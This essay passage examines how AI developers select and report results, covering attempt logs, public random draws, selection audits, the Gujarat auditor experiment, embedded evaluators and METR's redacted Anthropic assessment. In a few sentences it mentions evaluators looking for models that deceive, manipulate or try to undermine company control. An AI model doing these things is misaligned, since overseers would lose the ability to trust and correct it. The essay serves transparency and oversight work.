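### GPT-2's "10 tries" and "uncurated" images

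OpenAI published an early form of sampling statement in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2. The announcement included eight passages that GPT-2 had written in response to prompts, and OpenAI labeled each with the number of tries it took. Three were first tries. A news story about unicorns that speak English took 10 tries, and a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy took 25. The eight passages took 70 tries in total.

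The labels showed that GPT-2 often needed several tries, but "10 tries" is ambiguous. OpenAI may have stopped at the first good story, which would suggest a success rate of roughly one in ten, or it may have generated ten and picked the best, in which case several could have been good. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) adds that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones.

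The labels also leave out how many prompts OpenAI tried. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged choosing the samples by hand and "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", although it thought they were fairly representative. In May 2019, it released about 250,000 unselected GPT-2 outputs for each model and setting for researchers to study.

Researchers who build image generators often publish grids of "uncurated" samples, meaning nobody picked the best ones. In a 2018 paper on the image generator StyleGAN, Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila showed a grid of uncurated faces and noted in the caption that they had used a setting that makes faces look better on average but less varied. An uncurated grid therefore shows what a system typically produces at the settings its makers chose, and customers may use different ones.

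Selection can also be automated. When OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E in January 2021, it generated 512 images for each caption, had another model rank them, and showed the top 32. No person had picked those images, but they were still the best sixteenth of the output. OpenAI stated both numbers and the rule, so readers could take the selection into account.

### Blind trials in robotics

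Robotics papers have often reported a success rate and little else. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complained in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that many left out the number of runs, the starting conditions and the definition of success. Some recent papers report much more.

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard way of training a robot arm with a new one that collects more training data in situations where the robot has failed. The arm had to put a marker in a holder, place a nut on a peg, and press a rope into two clips. In each round of testing, the researchers used 50 starting positions that neither version had trained on. They shuffled the order of the two versions and hid from the operator which one was running, so the operator could not favor either by placing the objects more carefully. After 2,550 test episodes, the new method finished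 ahead by 34, 10 and 16 percentage points on the three tasks.

The researchers also chose the paper's pictures by a rule. For each task, they show the successful episode of median length, so they could not pick an unusually quick one. The pictures still show only successes, so readers can learn about failures only from the published rates. On the rope task, the new method's robot seated 50% of the clips in the final round, so it completed the whole task in at most half of its episodes.

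The study also shows how much human help can matter. During data collection, an operator could take over when the robot struggled, and Ankile and colleagues report that person and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes. A company could truthfully advertise that figure without mentioning the operator.

Even careful researchers leave some attempts out of their results. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports 1,800 blind trials on real robots. In a footnote, the researchers disclose that they ran nearly 2,700 but left some out because those came from earlier stages of the work. That may be a good reason, but readers could not assess it if the researchers had given only the smaller number.

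### STREAM: tests for chemical and biological risks

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and publish the results in reports that accompany new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what those reports should include in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and settled on 28 criteria, each of which a report can satisfy fully, partly or not at all.

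Many of the criteria cover information that belongs in a sampling statement. The company should specify which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on. It should describe the prompts and tools, and give the number of runs and a margin of error. It should also say whether it used best-of-n.

A low score on these tests makes a model look safe, so a company that wants good publicity has a reason to make too few attempts. Counting the best of n attempts makes these tests more realistic, because an attacker can retry too. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With better supporting software, a larger computing budget and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%.

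STREAM also requires a company that concludes its model is not dangerous to describe results that would have led it to the opposite conclusion. For full credit, the company must also say whether it preregistered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible outside organization. For example, a company might tell a government AI institute before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. Without a threshold set in advance, the company could find a reassuring explanation for any score.

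Some details could help an attacker. Companies can leave these out without losing credit if they show them to an independent organization and publish its statement about them.

The standard covers only how well a company reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report could meet the standard even if the tests were badly flawed, as long as it gave outsiders enough information to notice the flaws.

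### Three model reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed available. The researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral judges of its value, but they asked each company to comment on their assessment before finalizing it.

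They counted 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives. At least one report partly satisfied 16 of these, but no single test came close to that total:

| Report | Most criteria at least partly satisfied for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report even partly satisfied the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the company had prompted the model, or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusions about its model's capabilities.

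The choice of test format affected what readers could learn. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developer later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hid nothing, since it stated which format it used and the developer had not yet made the recommendation. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

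Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so that comparison favors Gemini.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on companies writing better reports. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took the results that companies and others had already published and built a public tool that displays what is missing from them. Each card combines information about a benchmark, the model and the test run. It tells the reader:

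- whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test;
- how complete the benchmark's documentation is;
- whether the model's developer or someone else reported the score;
- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

A reader can choose a technical view or a plain-language one, which might say that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

The researchers applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the temperature or the limit on answer length. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

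Only 1.8% of combinations of model and benchmark had results from more than one source. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

The median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields that the tool looks for, or 10.7%. This probably understates how much benchmark developers document, because the tool gets much of its information from another database, which had records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

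Readers also can't learn from a card how many results a company discarded. Reuel and colleagues decided that pilot runs and plans made before a test belong in a separate preregistration, and gave each card a place to link to one, but none of the 635 benchmarks had such a link.

### Letting a public random number choose

A viewer who reads a sampling statement still has to trust the company's numbers. Cryptography can reduce the amount of trust needed. For the 20 attempts at the bill-splitting app, the procedure would work like this:

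1. The company numbers its attempts and saves a record of each one, including the prompt, the full output, the screen recording and whether it succeeded. Together these records form the attempt log.
2. It puts each record through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same one.
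3. It publishes the 20 fingerprints in order, along with the number of successes. It also names a public random number that does not exist yet, such as the one that the service drand will publish at noon the next day, and the formula it will use to turn that number into a choice of attempts.
4. When the number appears, anyone can apply the formula. The simplest one is to divide by 20, take the remainder and add 1. If the number were 8,675,309, the remainder would be 9, so the company would have to show attempt 10. Hashing the number with an extra digit added gives further draws.
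5. The company shows the attempts that the formula picked, whether they succeeded or failed, and releases their records. Viewers compute the fingerprints themselves and compare them with the published ones.

If a company's agent succeeded 7 times in 20 and the formula picks three of the 20 attempts, there is a 3% chance that all three succeeded and a 25% chance that all three failed. Few marketing departments would accept those odds for a launch video, but the company could keep its best attempt as the main video and post the three drawn attempts next to it.

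The draw also discourages lying about the number of successes. Suppose the company counted seven failures as successes and claimed 14 out of 20. The formula would have a 75% chance of picking at least one of those seven, and viewers could then see from the recording that the app had failed.

The company has to publish the fingerprints before the random number exists. If it already knew the number, it could shuffle its attempts until the formula picked three successes, which would take about 33 shuffles on average. It also has to publish the fingerprints where people will notice them. Otherwise it could prepare several logs and reveal only the one with the most favorable draw.

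The main weakness is that the company can leave attempts out of the log. With a success rate of 35%, it would need about 60 attempts to get 20 successes. It could then log only those 20, publish their fingerprints and use the random number to choose among them. Every draw would show a working app, and every fingerprint would match. The fingerprints prove that the company has not changed the log since publishing them, but an outsider would have to compare the log with other records, such as computing bills, to find out whether it is complete.

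## Independent audits of what was selected

In a selection audit, an outside auditor compares the results a company has shown with its log of attempts. The auditor also has to find any attempts the company never logged, which fingerprints and public random numbers can't reveal.

Take the company that made 60 attempts at the bill-splitting app, logged only the 20 that worked and now claims a perfect record. An auditor could check the claim in five steps:

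1. Get the attempt log and the raw recordings, and agree on what counts as an attempt. Crashed runs and runs with earlier prompts should count unless the company can justify leaving them out.
2. Test whether the log is complete by comparing it with records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing jobs and bills.
3. Draw a random sample of attempts, watch the recordings and judge whether each one succeeded.
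4. Run the same request again on the same version of the agent, along with some new requests.
5. Compare the findings with what the company showed. The auditor identifies the attempt in the video, ranks it among the others and notes what the editor removed.

The auditor can then publish a short statement, such as "The video shows one of 20 successes in 60 attempts." Rivals would learn nothing from it about how the company trained its model, so the company has little reason to keep it secret.

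### Finding the missing attempts

In the second step, the auditor has to start from the computing records and look for each job in the log. Starting from the log would never expose the fraud, because every attempt in it really happened.

If a company runs 60 attempts at $25 each but logs only 20, its bill should be $1,500 instead of $500. The extra $1,000 could easily go unnoticed among a large AI company's other computing costs, so the auditor needs records of individual jobs. If the auditor picks five of the 60 jobs at random, there is only a 0.3% chance that all five are in the log. Smaller omissions are harder to find. If 5% of a large number of jobs are missing from the log, the auditor must check 59 randomly chosen jobs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

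A company could hide attempts from this check by running them on a contractor's account. Auditors can ask employees about such attempts, but a determined company might still conceal them. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Rerunning the request lets an auditor check a claim even if the log is false. An agent that succeeds a third of the time has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten new attempts would almost certainly disprove the claim of a perfect record. But a modest exaggeration could take hundreds of runs to detect. Some demonstrations, like the $20,000 C compiler, are also too expensive to repeat, and the company may have retired the model before the audit.

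### Who pays: an experiment in Gujarat

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picked and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four features:

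- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of being paid by the plant. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements soon afterward. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
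- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest or incompetent auditors.

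The plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment mostly tested the changes together, so it doesn't show, for example, how well central payment would work without back-checks. The results may also depend on conditions that AI demonstrations lack. Particulate readings have an accepted method and a legal limit, and plants had reason to fear a regulator that could punish them once it knew their true emissions. No regulator sets a minimum success rate for coding agents. Still, AI companies have the same reason as the plants to prefer lenient auditors, and auditors who hope for more work still have an incentive to be lenient.

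### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the past, evaluators mostly tested AI models from outside the company, often just before release. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have prevented incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside a company can also see tests that it never publishes, as a selection audit requires.

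In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's risk reports. It could have blocked publication of an earlier METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

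A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

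| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each evaluator's agreement |
| Who pays | A central fund | Donors fund METR, and Anthropic supplies free computing | METR takes no fee |
| Who checks the auditor | Technical staff who repeat a random sample of measurements | No announced back-checks | No announced back-checks |
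| Who can hold back findings | Not the plant | Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations, has never taken money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free tokens (computing credit for running models) from companies it evaluates. Its dependence on these companies for access matters more, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, much as a Gujarat plant could hire a different auditor. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce that pressure, but only a few organizations have the skills for this work, so the pool may be small.

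Transluce's six-week project comes closest to a selection audit. Its staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They could find that the tests miss a problem even though the published scores suggest there is none. But the project covers alignment tests made after a model's main training, not launch videos or capability scores.

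Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Like a sampling statement for a video, this explanation can show readers what kind of information is missing, even though they may not see everything.

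A company's right to delay publication of an audit can matter as much as a right to redact it. If a launch video spreads as fast as Google's Gemini video did, an audit published even a month later would reach most viewers too late. A delay does less harm when the audit covers general safety practices, and a short one may be necessary if the evaluator has found a security flaw that the company needs to fix.

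### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first big test of these arrangements was an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

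Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

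Readers can check only part of the case. The main public measurement uses an index that combines benchmark scores, and it puts the recent rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier rate may have been understated, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Someone with only the public numbers could defend almost no acceleration or a near tripling, so confidence in "about twice" depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't see.

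Readers' conclusions also depend on which models they can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The data on Anthropic's internal models make that much harder to argue.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a description of what sped up one company's research could help another speed up its own. People who worry about the pace of AI have as much reason as Anthropic's shareholders to want that information kept private. Anthropic's more general reasons for withholding information from the public are that malicious actors could use some of it and that facts about computing and training are commercially sensitive.

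In November, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the material.

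A company that decides which of an auditor's evidence to release can present a selective picture, just as it can with a launch video. There is no sign that Anthropic removed evidence to look better. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and Anthropic broadly agrees with the report. But the finding of rapid progress doesn't clearly hurt Anthropic, because it impresses customers and investors as well as alarming people who worry about AI. Letting the finding stand is therefore weaker evidence of candor than if it were simply bad news.

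The investigation did find one case of selective disclosure. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

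The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how uncertain the company was and how close the estimate was to its early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR found the omissions by comparing what the company had published with its internal information, which is also the last step of a selection audit. Nobody could have found them from the public report alone.

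Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. As when a clinical trial's sponsor drops an outcome, readers may wonder whether the result would have been embarrassing, but METR did disclose the change. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work, and that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

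Six weeks before METR's report on Anthropic came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one, and companies can get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. METR's report fell well short of that standard, which was Anthropic's choice, not METR's.

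The back-checks in Gujarat suggest a partial remedy for redacted reports. A second evaluator, whom the company didn't choose, could read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organization's judgment.

Cotra doubts that auditing should be the priority. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence, because companies' claims about whether they could lose control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring that risk. Her objection is persuasive for broad claims about safety, but it has little force against an audit of a launch video, because ordinary records can confirm or disprove a precise claim such as "20 of 60 attempts worked."

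### Claims too dangerous to show

Sometimes a company has a good reason not to demonstrate a result publicly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and left out the methods, because attackers might use them before owners could replace vulnerable systems. The companies had told the US government first.

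According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms now in use. The agency published no details either, but its confirmation is much better evidence than a company's own announcement because it has the expertise to judge the mathematics and doesn't sell AI models. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer, unaffected standards to the first half of 2027, which fits the claim because a publicity stunt wouldn't require that effort.

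The agency's confirmation is enough for a network operator deciding how soon to replace old encryption. But the public does not know how many algorithms the models attacked without success, how much computing they used, or how much help they got from people. An official with access to the full results could publish those numbers without revealing which algorithms are weak.

Cryptographers can also prove some abilities without explaining them. If a company says it can break a certain kind of lock, an outsider can make a new one and ask the company to open it. The method stays secret, but a public test would reveal which kind of lock is vulnerable, so the test would have to be held privately in front of a trusted agency. The company can also publish a fingerprint of its written proof, as in an attempt log. When it releases the proof years later, anyone can confirm that it had the document in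 2026.

### What regulators can demand

METR and the other evaluators work inside AI companies with the companies' agreement. Some new laws give governments a right to information about AI tests, although lawmakers wrote these laws to address catastrophes rather than advertising.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every few months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets and security information from published documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version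 for five years.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. "Misleading" could cover a selected demonstration. If a company published 300 refusals to help make a biological weapon and left out a hundred failures, each transcript would be genuine, but California's attorney general could argue that the collection misled the public. The company could answer that it acted in good faith, which is a defense if the statement was reasonable. SB 53 doesn't apply to a video of an agent building an app, however the company chose it, because the video isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

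New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if they make false statements or fail to file required reports. The version that the legislature first passed would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which is part of what an auditor would need.

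The US has no comparable law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works like a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that June. Government testers with access to a model can choose their own tasks, so they don't need to trust the company's choice of results. But the public learns little from those tests, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted when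 it announced METR's access, but a pledge of that kind doesn't specify what an auditor may see.

Only the European Union directly addresses which test results a company shows. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

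Five random samples are enough to expose crude cherry-picking. If a model succeeds a third of the time, the chance that all five samples are successes is 0.4%. They are much less useful for finding rare failures, since a model that does something dangerous in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of producing five harmless samples. The developer also draws the samples itself, so it could keep drawing until they looked good. Using a public random number, or having the AI Office draw the samples, would make this harder.

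Under the AI Act, the AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete or misleading information. However, the reports go to the AI Office, not the public, and they concern large-scale risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

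None of these rules requires a company to disclose how many attempts it took to make a launch video. If the FTC suspects that a video misled consumers, it can investigate under ordinary advertising law and demand internal records, which is the nearest thing to a legal right to an attempt log. A business or agency that buys AI systems can write a selection audit into the contract without waiting for an investigation, and can choose and pay the auditor itself.
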